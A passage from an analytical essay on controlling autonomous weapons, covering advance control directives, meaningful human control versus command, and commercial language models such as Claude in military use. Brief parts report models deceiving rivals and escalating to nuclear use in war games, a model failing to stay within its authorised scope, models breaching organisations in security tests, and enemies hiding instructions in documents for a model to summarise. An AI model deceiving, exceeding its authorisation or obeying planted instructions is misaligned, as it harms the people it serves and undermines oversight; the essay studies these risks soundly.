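7. If the scene matches none of the situations the team rehearsed, do not strike.
8. Record all sensor data and decisions, and report them when the link returns.

The aircraft's estimate for the building is 20%, so line 4 makes it wait, which leaves two expected deaths in the town. If line 6 had told the aircraft to go home as soon as the link failed, the expected deaths would be five. The main attraction of the method is that the commander can discuss that difference with a lawyer on the ground.

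Line 6 is also relevant to an American rule. According to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), under the 2012 United States directive on autonomy in weapons, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its operators intended should seek their input or stop. Without a link to them, it could only stop. A control directive records what the operators intend the weapon to do if the link is down, so a later strike could arguably still be within their intentions.

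The team still has to make the difficult judgements itself. If the chance that the building is occupied were between 10% and 15%, line 4 would make the aircraft wait, even though striking at once would cause fewer expected deaths. The commander may have good reasons for a strict limit on killing bystanders. The directive has a place to record those reasons, but the team has to work them out first.

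Line 7, though cautious, can also lead to more deaths than striking at once. If the aircraft wrongly treats one scene in four as unfamiliar, its chance of destroying the launcher by waiting falls from 60% to 45%. Expected deaths in the town then rise from 2.0 to 2.75, compared with 2.5 from striking at once.

### Deciding for other people

One objection is that a patient who signs a care directive decides about their own body, while a commander decides about other people's lives. Devitt considers part of this objection, that commanders might take the process less seriously because they are not in danger themselves. She replies that they still risk legal responsibility and moral injury, the lasting psychological harm that can follow from taking part in something one believes is wrong.

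Her reply explains why a commander would be careful, but not what entitles the commander to decide. Doctors follow a care directive because the patient consented to it, but the people in the building have not consented to anything. The medical model cannot supply the commander's authority, which has to come from the state and the laws of war. A closer comparison would be a standing order, in which a doctor authorises nurses to give a drug to any patient who meets certain conditions. Like the commander, the doctor decides in advance about other people and answers for the result. The comparison is still imperfect, because the drug is supposed to help the person who receives it.

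Medical directives also began as a way to refuse treatment, and patients took them up in the 1970s to avoid interventions such as tube feeding and resuscitation near the end of life. A mistaken refusal of treatment may kill the patient who made it, but mistakenly permitting force may kill somebody else, so a control directive needs a stricter rule for cases it doesn't cover, such as line 7, despite the drawbacks.

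### Futures that nobody rehearsed

Care directives have a poor record even in medicine. Devitt draws on a 2020 article by the palliative-care doctor Sean Morrison, who called them "clear, simple, and wrong". They helped some patients, including people with dementia and elderly New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic. But there is a lot of evidence that they don't improve the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and few conversations are detailed enough to cover the combinations of illness and treatment that may arise.

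Devitt says armed forces should take this evidence seriously, but offers two replies to it. The first is that people can restrict a machine to functions they can plan for. The second is that a machine, unlike a patient, cannot change its mind about the agreement or depart from the authorised actions.

The first reply works well for a torpedo sent against a particular ship. It is weaker for an aircraft over a town, because restricting the aircraft doesn't restrict the enemy or the civilians. The second reply can also be used against control directives. When a care directive doesn't fit the patient's condition, a doctor or relative can notice and work out what the patient would have wanted, but nobody can do this for an aircraft without a communications link.

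Devitt's chapter gives a similar warning from military history. At the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, the British used a detailed, phased plan instead of orders that left subordinates room to adapt, which nearly led to disaster. She concludes that commanders and autonomous systems must both be agile. A directive could allow for this by authorising several courses of action, but each extra one adds to what the team must rehearse and the commander must understand.

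Simulation can help a team consider more possible futures. Devitt describes a tool for a military wargame simulator that adds sensor errors, delays messages and corrupts data, so that planners can see how a mission goes wrong. The tool needed more development before anyone could validate it. Schraagen passes on a more general warning that simulation makes it easy to demonstrate almost anything under ideal conditions, which rarely exist in the real world. Rehearsing many scenarios may also make a team overconfident about those it has not rehearsed.

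### When a directive should lapse

Devitt expects armed forces to build up a library of directives and update them with new test results and lessons from each operation. She gives no rule for when a signed directive expires, but directives need one because the commander's knowledge becomes less reliable with every hour after signing.

Wood (2026), who writes on the ethics of war at Hamburg University of Technology, offers a basis for such a rule. He argues independently of Devitt that people can control a weapon through limits they set beforehand, even if nobody supervises it afterwards. They probably need more extensive precautions as the time and distance between launch and impact grow. In one of his examples, an anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from farm machinery. Its users might send it over farmland only at night, when the farmers are at home. A directive for that weapon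 should therefore expire before dawn, even if the weapon still has fuel.

Wood's argument assumes that users act in good faith and know the weapon's weaknesses. He compares an autonomous weapon to a thermostat that its owner sets in the morning, forgetting that a colleague with a medical condition is coming to visit. The room gets too cold, but Wood says the thermostat was under control throughout and the owner failed in a duty. By Wood's own reasoning, then, a directive can make a commander responsible for a strike without making the strike right.

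The expiry time matters most when the link is down. A commander who learns at 08:30 that refugees have entered the search area can withdraw the directive, but the aircraft won't receive the message and will act on the directive until it expires at 10:00. The drafting team therefore has to base the directive's expiry time on how long the facts behind it are likely to stay true, and build that time into the aircraft before take-off.

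## Human control or human command

When an aircraft loses its radio link and follows a directive its commander signed that morning, no one is supervising it, but people disagree about whether it is out of human control. The usual standard, meaningful human control, depends on whether people can still be responsible for what such a machine does. The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase, which spread partly because it was vague enough for states that disagreed about autonomous weapons to use. But engineers can't build to a vague requirement, and some military researchers now want a different standard, meaningful human command. Under this standard, people would set the intent, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine would decide how to carry out the task.

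### Tracking and tracing

A precise definition of control comes from two Dutch-based philosophers, Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is also their own. Someone whose agoraphobia keeps them indoors while a neighbour needs help outside recognises a good reason to act but can't respond to it. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons, but through a process that belongs to somebody else. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven turned these ideas into two conditions for machines:

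- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend.
- **Tracing:** for whatever the system does, at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do, and understands that others may hold them responsible for it.

Tracking concerns what the system would do if the facts were different. If there were children at the target, it would have to detect them and change its behaviour, and if there were none, behave accordingly. A good test record doesn't prove that it would. In one well-known case, an image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies well, but most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. The classifier was detecting the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

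Tracing can locate responsibility in a choice made before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to drive carefully at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible for choosing to drink before driving. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, that person would be responsible instead. Similarly, a commander can be responsible for an aircraft that is out of contact if they knew how it would behave.

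Neither condition requires anybody to watch the machine or hold a veto. Conversely, a person at the controls may have little meaningful control. Merel Ekelhof describes a conventional air strike in which a pilot flies through cloud at night with a satellite-guided bomb. People on the ground have already chosen the target, checked that it is lawful and estimated the civilian harm. The pilot never sees the target, but flies to the release area and authorises the drop when the onboard computer suggests it.

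The definition doesn't specify whose reasons the system should track, so a weapon might follow the legislature's reasons and ignore the commander's. It doesn't set a level of reliability either. Every sensor fails sometimes, and somebody has to decide how often is too often. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven accept that people who disagree about values may also disagree about whether a system is under control. They distinguish control from goodness, because people can have full control of a machine and use it for bad ends.

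### Different weapons, different levels of control

Amoroso, a lawyer, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of technology, argue in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that no single level of human control suits every weapon. They hold that people, not machines, must prevent a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians, remain open to criminal responsibility if the weapon breaks the law, and make the decisions about life and death, because a machine is not a moral agent. How closely people must be involved depends on what the weapon attacks, where it operates, and how it senses and decides.

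Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale of five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | Division of work | When they would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Always |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | Always |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Targets planned in advance, or places without civilians |
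| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can abort | Defence against objects such as incoming missiles |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Only if time and area are so limited that the choice of target is really a person's |

Levels 1 and 2 are the default. States could use level 3 or 4 only for internationally agreed exceptions. A weapon that loiters, learns or operates in a swarm should usually stay at level 1 or 2, because its behaviour is harder to predict.

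Their case against level 5 depends on what a commander can know. They borrow a definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, under which a commander controls an outcome *x* if there is an order such that:

- if the commander gave it, *x* would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
- if the commander did not give it, *x* would not occur in those situations.

Commanders don't have to be certain of the outcome, because it can be a matter of probability. But they need good grounds for thinking the real battlefield resembles the one they had in mind. They often won't have such grounds in a crowded town, with other machines about and an enemy trying to surprise them. If the weapon then kills civilians, the commander can plausibly say nobody could have foreseen it.

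Some armed forces seem to share this caution. An early version of Britain's Brimstone missile could only search for its own targets, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force had it modified so that a person could pick the target with a laser.

This default is stricter than tracking and tracing, which a level 5 weapon could satisfy in principle. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still forbid the weapon because people can rarely be confident beforehand that it will satisfy those conditions. That is a sensible way to treat uncertainty when civilians are nearby, but if a weapon needs human approval before every attack, an enemy can stop it from attacking by jamming its radio.

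### Control as a design requirement

Engineers at TNO have tried to turn the standard into something they can design and test. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) start from the principle that only people should make moral decisions. They define a moral decision broadly, as any decision that affects human values, including privacy. A machine may still carry out a moral decision that a person has made.

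A guided torpedo carries out its crew's decision to attack a particular ship. An uncrewed vessel with orders to neutralise anything it classifies as a threat has more freedom to interpret its instructions. Van Diggelen and colleagues admit that no clear boundary separates carrying out a moral decision from making one, and they leave the distinction to expert judgement. This weakens the requirement where it matters most, because the dispute about autonomous weapons is largely about where that boundary lies.

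The requirement is more useful for dividing work within a team. The researchers describe "team design patterns", reusable ways of sharing tasks between people and machines. For example, a surveillance drone might fly itself until its operator sees civilians and decides whether it should stay low. Or a person might decide before the flight that it must never fly low over civilians. People have more time to think before a mission but better information during it, so the researchers recommend settling as much as possible in advance and keeping the ability to adjust.

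Handing a decision back to a person can make matters worse. If an automated car suddenly returns control to its driver in heavy traffic, the driver has no time to understand the situation but may still get the blame for a crash. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs an impact.

*Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) describes five patterns of control and what each requires of people.

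| Pattern | What people need | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time control by one person | An accurate picture of the present situation | A small reconnaissance drone |
| Real-time control by several people | Partial pictures that they combine | The crew of a Reaper drone |
| Prior control of actions | The ability to anticipate what the machine will meet | The Harpy |
| Prior control through a goal | The same, plus an understanding of how the machine pursues the goal | A navigation system given a destination |
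| Human-machine teaming | Justified trust in the machine as a team member | Soldiers and robots clearing a building |

The paper counts the Harpy as controlled because it searches for at most two hours, it targets a particular kind of radar signal, and its makers did not design it for cities. Amoroso and Tamburrini are more worried about the Harpy NG, a newer version that can search for up to nine hours, during which an enemy could move a radar next to a school. The two positions are compatible, because a commander who can predict what will happen in the target area over two hours may not be able to do so over nine.

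Control through a goal is harder. The researchers cite the 2017 film *Slaughterbots*, in which tiny drones hunt people whose faces match a photograph. To control such a drone, an operator would have to know what it does if the target is standing in a crowd or resembles somebody else. The researchers think an operator is unlikely to know this, so the drones fail their test. They consider goals such as "win the battle" far too ambiguous for this kind of control. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment.

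### What eight soldiers said about robot teammates

The 2023 work included a study in which eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual town where an explosion had damaged a block of flats. In the mission, teams of three soldiers and five dog-shaped robots searched for victims and possible attackers. The robots carried cameras, heat sensors and microphones but no weapons, and they had the abilities that the researchers expected such robots to have about eight years later. A week after the simulation, the soldiers returned for a workshop on the values at stake in the mission.

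Some of the soldiers said that control mattered but should not require them to approve many of the robot's actions. They also felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. The researchers used these comments to draw up new requirements to limit communication and to show where the robot was and what it was doing. In the workshop, the soldiers wanted robots to help while people remained responsible, and thought human judgement was still critical in triage. They also noticed that a robot with its camera 70 cm above the ground may miss things that a standing person would see.

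These are useful comments on an early design, but they are weak evidence that the design gives people control. Van Diggelen and colleagues propose three measures: whether people feel in control, whether they have the knowledge and time to decide well, and whether they later judge the team's behaviour to be right. The study gathered opinions that bear on these measures, but it did not compare designs or score decisions. People can also feel in control of a machine when they are only agreeing with it.

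### When approval becomes agreement

Levels 2 to 4 of the scale depend on a person who thinks about the machine's proposals. Delegates in Geneva use the term "nominal human control" for cases in which a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy. Two researchers at Dstl, Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, give six dimensions along which human control varies, which help to show what such a person lacks:

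- freedom to choose among the possible actions
- the ability to change what the system does
- enough time to decide
- an understanding of the situation
- an understanding of the system
- the ability to predict its behaviour

An operator with an abort button and two seconds to use it can change what the system does, but probably lacks the time or understanding to do so well.

Even an operator with enough time may defer to the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's decisions too much. Amoroso and Tamburrini say it gets worse when a person's only role is to override decisions the machine has already made. They cite this as an established finding but give no figures for the size of the effect. Trusting the machine too little leads operators to ignore good advice and take on more work themselves.

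The soldiers' study can't show how often people merely agree, because it didn't present them with a series of right and wrong proposals. The trials of DARPA's triage software don't show this either, because they measured trust and willingness to delegate.

A test of an operator's judgement would have to mix wrong proposals with right ones and count each kind of error separately. Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine proposes 1,000 attacks and 50 of the proposals are wrong. An operator who approves everything is correct 95% of the time without exercising any judgement. An operator who rejects half of the wrong proposals, and mistakenly rejects 2% of the right ones, is correct 95.6% of the time. Their scores are almost the same, but the second operator has prevented 25 wrongful attacks. An armed force that reported only overall accuracy could therefore treat an operator who approves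 everything as a safeguard.

Designers can help operators by showing them why the machine proposes an attack, and trainers can teach them where it is likely to fail. The soldiers' complaint about workload suggests that fewer requests for approval might also help, but that would mean settling more decisions beforehand or letting the machine make them.

### Commander's intent

Mission command is the military tradition in which a commander states what an operation should achieve and why, sets the limits and the acceptable risk, and lets subordinates work out how. It dates back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, and NATO and many Western forces now profess it, though they practise it in different ways. Its central document is the commander's intent, which Australian doctrine defines as a clear and concise statement of the operation's purpose, method and end state.

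The purpose matters because plans fail. Suppose an officer has orders to hold a bridge so that the enemy cannot cross the river. If the enemy starts to wade across upstream, the officer may leave the bridge to stop them, because holding the bridge no longer serves the purpose. This is known in doctrine as "disciplined initiative" and is considered a duty.

Devitt used the phrase "meaningful human command" for her advance control directives. In a chapter with the same main title, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use it for mission command instead. A human commander would give a machine an intent, and the machine would choose its actions within that intent. The machine could also divide its mission into parts and delegate them to other machines.

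Hepworth and colleagues make three main arguments against meaningful human control. Constant supervision needs a radio link that an enemy can jam. It also slows the machine to human speed, although speed is one of the main reasons for having it. And armed forces already assign responsibility through command, so a standard based on one operator's ability to intervene fits them badly.

These arguments work against control as the chapter defines it, in which an operator directly oversees the system and can intervene. Tracking and tracing, and prior control, don't need a constant link, so the arguments don't work against them. Hussein Abbass, who co-wrote the chapter, also co-wrote the 2025 paper that counts prior control as meaningful human control. Command adds permission for the machine to depart from its instructions when they no longer serve the purpose.

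### Which principles a machine can meet

To see whether mission command can include machines, Hepworth and colleagues compare the doctrines of NATO and five countries and pick the six principles that appear most often. They then revise Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment for the Association of the United States Army.

| Principle | Can a machine meet it? Bunker (2020) | Hepworth and colleagues (2026) |
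|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | In some contexts | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | In some contexts | Yes |
| Mission orders | In some contexts | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | In some contexts | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

They keep "no" as the answer for mutual trust because a machine can't trust its commander, even though the commander can have confidence in the machine. For shared understanding, they accept a working model of the mission, its limits and the commander's intent in place of human understanding. Mission orders suit a machine because they give it objectives and constraints. They argue that a machine can show initiative by combining simple actions into a response that nobody programmed for that event.

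The "yes" for risk acceptance overstates what machines can do. A machine can calculate that a route carries a 10% chance of detection and choose it if the limit is 15%. But accepting a risk in the military sense includes answering for the result, which only the commander who set the limit can do.

The upgrades to "yes" also rest on thin evidence. Hepworth and colleagues cite recent advances in AI, but their case for the new ratings relies mainly on a fictional story in which the machine has the abilities being rated. Elsewhere in the chapter, they say that researchers working on shared understanding have "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined" machines' understanding, so a commander could not yet test whether a particular machine deserves the "yes".

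### The vehicle that took a detour

In the story, a soldier is badly wounded and needs surgery. Enemy air defences rule out a helicopter, so the commander sends the soldier to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The commander explains the mission aloud, and the vehicle proposes three routes. One is fast but exposed, one runs partly under trees, and one is well hidden but slow and steep.

The commander picks the route under the trees and tells the vehicle to prioritise concealment over speed. The vehicle must report if its risk of detection rises above the agreed level and send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. It repeats the mission back to confirm it.

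On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2–3% to the journey, so the vehicle only informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, because the intent was to save the soldier, stay hidden and avoid delay. When contact resumes, the commander approves the decision, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

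The story supports giving machines a purpose as well as a list of limits. A vehicle that stopped at 5% might have left the soldier to die beside a fallen tree. But the case is an easy one, because the vehicle's task is to help the person it endangers and the extra delay is small. The commander approved the decision only after it was made, so the approval could not have prevented a mistake. At that stage a commander can still call back a vehicle that has taken the wrong road, but would be too late to stop a bomb that had already been dropped.

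### Sharing an intent and bearing a duty

The main objection to command is that a machine cannot be a subordinate. In 2021, Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote that no existing or foreseeable weapon genuinely understands higher-level goals and intentions. Machines have since become much better at interpreting instructions in ordinary language, so the claim about foreseeable weapons now looks too strong. But a machine that interprets instructions fluently still might not recognise what its commander would want in an unfamiliar situation. The officer who leaves the bridge knows why armies stop river crossings and shares years of training with the commander who gave the order.

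Hepworth and colleagues reply that a machine needs a model that produces the right behaviour within bounds people have tested, and the ability to explain its choices, but it doesn't need to understand as people do. This answer is reasonable for tasks that testers can largely cover, such as driving along a track. It is weaker when intent matters most, because commanders rely on intent when something happens that nobody planned for or tested.

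The other half of the objection is that a machine has no sense of duty. Human subordinates know they can face a court martial if they misuse their freedom, whereas a machine has nothing to lose and no obligations to anyone. Hepworth and colleagues answer that the machine receives only part of the commander's role. Australian doctrine lists the elements of command as responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability. Under the Hepworth proposal, people keep responsibility and accountability while the machine makes local decisions.

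That answers the worry that a machine might be blamed, but it removes one of the safeguards that make mission command work between people. Commanders can give subordinates wide freedom partly because the subordinates will answer for how they use it. A machine therefore needs narrower bounds than an officer of similar ability. Hepworth and colleagues also hold the military unit as a whole accountable, which could make it harder to identify who should have set those bounds.

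*Governing the ethical and effective behaviour of intelligent military systems* also warns that people will treat a machine as a comrade. In its example, a supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its reward function, and soldiers might conclude that it has grown fond of the sergeant. They may then credit it with loyalty or judgement that it doesn't have.

### The launcher under control and under command

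Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's default, the aircraft in the launcher case may not strike once its link has failed. A person must choose the target because the launcher is mobile, the aircraft searches for a long time, and civilians may be nearby. The aircraft can only follow the launcher and try to reconnect. The expected deaths in the town are 2.0 if the link returns in time for a later strike and 5.0 if it doesn't. If the probability of reconnecting in time is *q*, the expected number is 5 − 3*q*. An immediate strike leads to 2.5 expected deaths, so this policy does as well only if the link has at least an 83% chance of returning in time.

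Tracking and tracing could allow the aircraft to wait and then strike by itself. The commander would need to understand beforehand how it behaves without a link and accept responsibility for that behaviour. The aircraft would also have to respond to the possibility that people are in the building. If it assigned every building the same 20% chance of being occupied, whether full or empty, it would not be tracking whether people were inside. Waiting for the launcher to drive away is safer partly because it doesn't depend on that estimate, though the aircraft must still be able to tell when the new position is clear.

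Under meaningful human command, a commander might state the intent as "Protect the town by destroying the launcher. Avoid civilian deaths. Follow the launcher until you have a clear shot." The aircraft would wait if it gave weight to all three sentences, but would strike at once if it treated destroying the launcher as the whole purpose. A human pilot would probably see the difference between these two readings.

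The standards differ most when circumstances change. Suppose the launcher starts preparing to fire, and the chance of destroying it after waiting drops from 60% to 20%. Waiting would now lead to 4.0 expected deaths in the town, while striking at once would lead to 2.5 in total. The commander has forbidden any strike with more than a 10% chance of hitting civilians, and the aircraft's estimate is still 20%. If the aircraft treated this limit as the evacuation vehicle treated its 5% limit, it would strike anyway to serve the larger purpose. This would save 1.5 lives on average, but it would carry a one-in-five chance of killing ten people whom the commander had told the aircraft not to endanger.

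A commander can avoid this by stating which limits the machine may relax. Journey time can be flexible, because a commander loses little by approving a detour afterwards rather than beforehand. Only a person should be able to change the limit on endangering civilians, even though the aircraft will sometimes calculate that breaking it is better, because its probabilities may be wrong and nobody can reverse a strike.

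## Instructions in ordinary language: commercial AI models in military use

Commanders can now give a machine written instructions in plain English that specify which limits are fixed and which are flexible. Large language models, which are programs trained on huge collections of text, can follow such instructions, answer questions and, when connected to other software, carry out tasks. Armed forces mostly buy these models from commercial companies, so a commander's instructions are added to those someone else has already given the model.

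American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, a commercial AI model developed by Anthropic, since 2024. Anthropic spent much of 2026 in court with the US Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) after the two disagreed about what the department could use Claude for.

### Training, standing instructions, requests and contracts

The developer gives the first instructions through training. After a model has learned from text, the developer trains it further to follow written principles, such as being honest and refusing to help with serious crimes. The model produces answers, people or other software score them against the principles, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Unlike Arkin's governor, which keeps its rules in a memory that a lawyer could print out and read, a trained language model holds the principles only as tendencies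 spread across billions of numbers.

The organisation deploying the model then writes standing instructions, which the model receives at the start of every conversation. A defence ministry might write, "You assist logistics officers. Do not give advice on targets." Finally, the user types a request. Developers train models to put standing instructions ahead of users' requests, but the model receives both as text, and training cannot guarantee that it will keep to that order. An enemy could exploit this by hiding an instruction in a document that an analyst asks the model to summarise.

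The contract and the usage policy are separate from the model. A usage policy sets conditions on how customers may use a company's models, and it binds customers whether or not the model would comply with a forbidden request.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes most of these layers for Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users. Much of the description comes from Anthropic's own evidence, which the government did not rebut.

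| Layer | Who controls it | After the ministry starts using the model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer | The deployed copy stays fixed. The developer can offer a new model, which the ministry tests first |
| Monitoring software | The developer designs it | It records risk scores that the developer can't see, and it can't intervene |
| Standing instructions | The ministry or its contractor | They can rewrite them at any time |
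| Requests | Officers and analysts | The developer can't see them |
| Contract and usage policy | Both sides negotiate them | The developer has no technical means of enforcing them |

The developer therefore has great influence before delivery and almost none afterwards. Its earlier choices can still cause problems for a customer. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some requests from the agency's staff. The CDC could not have retrained the model itself, but Anthropic and its partners then arranged access that suited the agency's work.

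### Easy to write, hard to verify

For the aircraft in the launcher case, a commander could write: "Destroy the launcher, but hold fire if there is a real chance that civilians are in the building." Writing this takes a minute, and the instruction covers tents, buses and building sites without a separate formula for each. It also avoids the mismatch between text and formula in Arkin's cemetery rule, because a language model works from the text itself.

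It is hard to find out what the model takes "a real chance" to mean. With TNO's goal function, anyone who knows the weights can calculate how high the chance of civilians must be before the aircraft holds fire. The commander's sentence contains no such number, so a tester has to present the model with many buildings, each described in many ways, and record what it does. The model's decision may change with the wording or with details that should make no difference.

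Testing of this kind gives limited assurance. If a model makes no wrongful strike in 300 independent trials, the tester can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%, because a model with a 1% error rate would pass all 300 trials about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 trials without an error. The result also applies only to situations like those in the trials. Testers must start again with each new version, since developers replace a model like Claude with a newly trained one instead of editing a few lines of code.

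Asking the model for its reasons helps less than it seems to, because it can give a fluent explanation that doesn't match the process that produced its decision. Designers can reduce the problem by giving the model a smaller job. In DARPA's triage research, for example, the model rates the options and a simple calculation determines the choice.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested how language models behave when they play the leaders of countries in a crisis. The models ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, and each country chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

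In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts, working in teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the teams' responses. The two sets of responses broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive. When the researchers told a model that the players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, its choices did not change significantly. This suggests that describing the character a model should have may not be a reliable way to control it.

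Those models are now several generations old. Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, ran a newer set of games for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), using GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, they announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The 21 games lasted 329 turns.

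In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or made a concession, however badly it was losing, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. They also deceived each other by announcing one thing and doing another.

In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 was restrained when a game had no fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, so an armed force that tested it only without deadlines would have underestimated its tendency to escalate. This result is useful for planning tests, but the games don't show how likely a real government is to start a nuclear war after consulting a model. The models played leaders instead of advising them, nobody would really die, and no human players faced the same scenarios for comparison. Developers have also released newer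 models since.

Models that act through other software may also do things that nobody authorised. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

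### The two limits Anthropic kept

In autumn 2025 the Department of War was discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for generative AI. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both had always been part of the usage policy for the department, which otherwise allowed more than the commercial policy, including offensive cyber operations.

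In the launcher case, officers could have used Claude before the flight to compare plans or draft a control directive. If they had let Claude decide by itself whether to strike once the link was down, they would presumably have broken the second limit. Anthropic would not have known, because it cannot see what the department asks the model to do.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Meanwhile, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was exchanging draft terms by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

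Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from sensitive government systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

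Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that relied on it up to six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the American military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The department completed the paperwork on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael was still sending Amodei contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

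### An elected government or a developer

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and wrote that the president and the American people alone would decide the future of the armed forces. The argument behind the invective is serious. Voters can remove a government, and Congress can change the laws it must follow, but the public has no such power over a software company. If a supplier can forbid lawful operations, it helps set military policy without answering to anyone for the result.

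The argument is strongest when there is no time to negotiate. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. If that is accurate, officers might have had to make such a call during an incoming attack. Anthropic said publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that the company had never tried to restrict its technology in an ad hoc way.

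Amodei based his case largely on reliability. He told Michael that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". The company believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. A use can be lawful and still exceed what a model can do reliably, and the developer is well placed to know that limit, just as a crane's manufacturer is well placed to know its maximum load. Payne's games and the security breaches give some support to this caution, though none of them involved testing Claude in a weapon.

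Reliability is a better argument for the limit on weapons than for the one on surveillance. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But it also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That may well be true, but legislators should decide what the law should then forbid. The company also told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". A company can decline business for that reason, but a customer cannot test it the way it can test a claim about error rates.

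A limit based on reliability should also specify a test that the model could pass to have the limit lifted. The department evaluates each new Claude model before approving it, so it could challenge the company's judgement with its own results. If an independent trial showed that a later model identified targets better than trained crews, Anthropic would need a different reason to refuse.

The government's position also has a gap, because someone has to decide what "lawful" means in each case. Under the department's preferred clause, its own officials would usually decide first, often in secret, and a court might never hear the question. A government's authority over its armed forces also does not entitle it to every supplier's product on its own terms. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another company, and it has many to choose from. ExecutiveGov, a news site on federal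 contracting, reports that in May the department signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to deploy AI on its classified networks.

### Two statutes and two rulings

The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. On 27 August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most points. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. It also found that Anthropic did not meet the relevant law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary".

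Much of that ruling depends on the difference between the layers. In the four-page memorandum that justified the designation, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government produced no evidence that Anthropic had the technical means to do this, and it backed away from the claim. It still argued that Anthropic could secretly train its views into a model before delivery. The California court rejected this argument and noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. The remaining difference was the government's distrust of the company, which the court traced mainly to Anthropic's public statements. But the court also made clear that the department could choose any supplier it liked.

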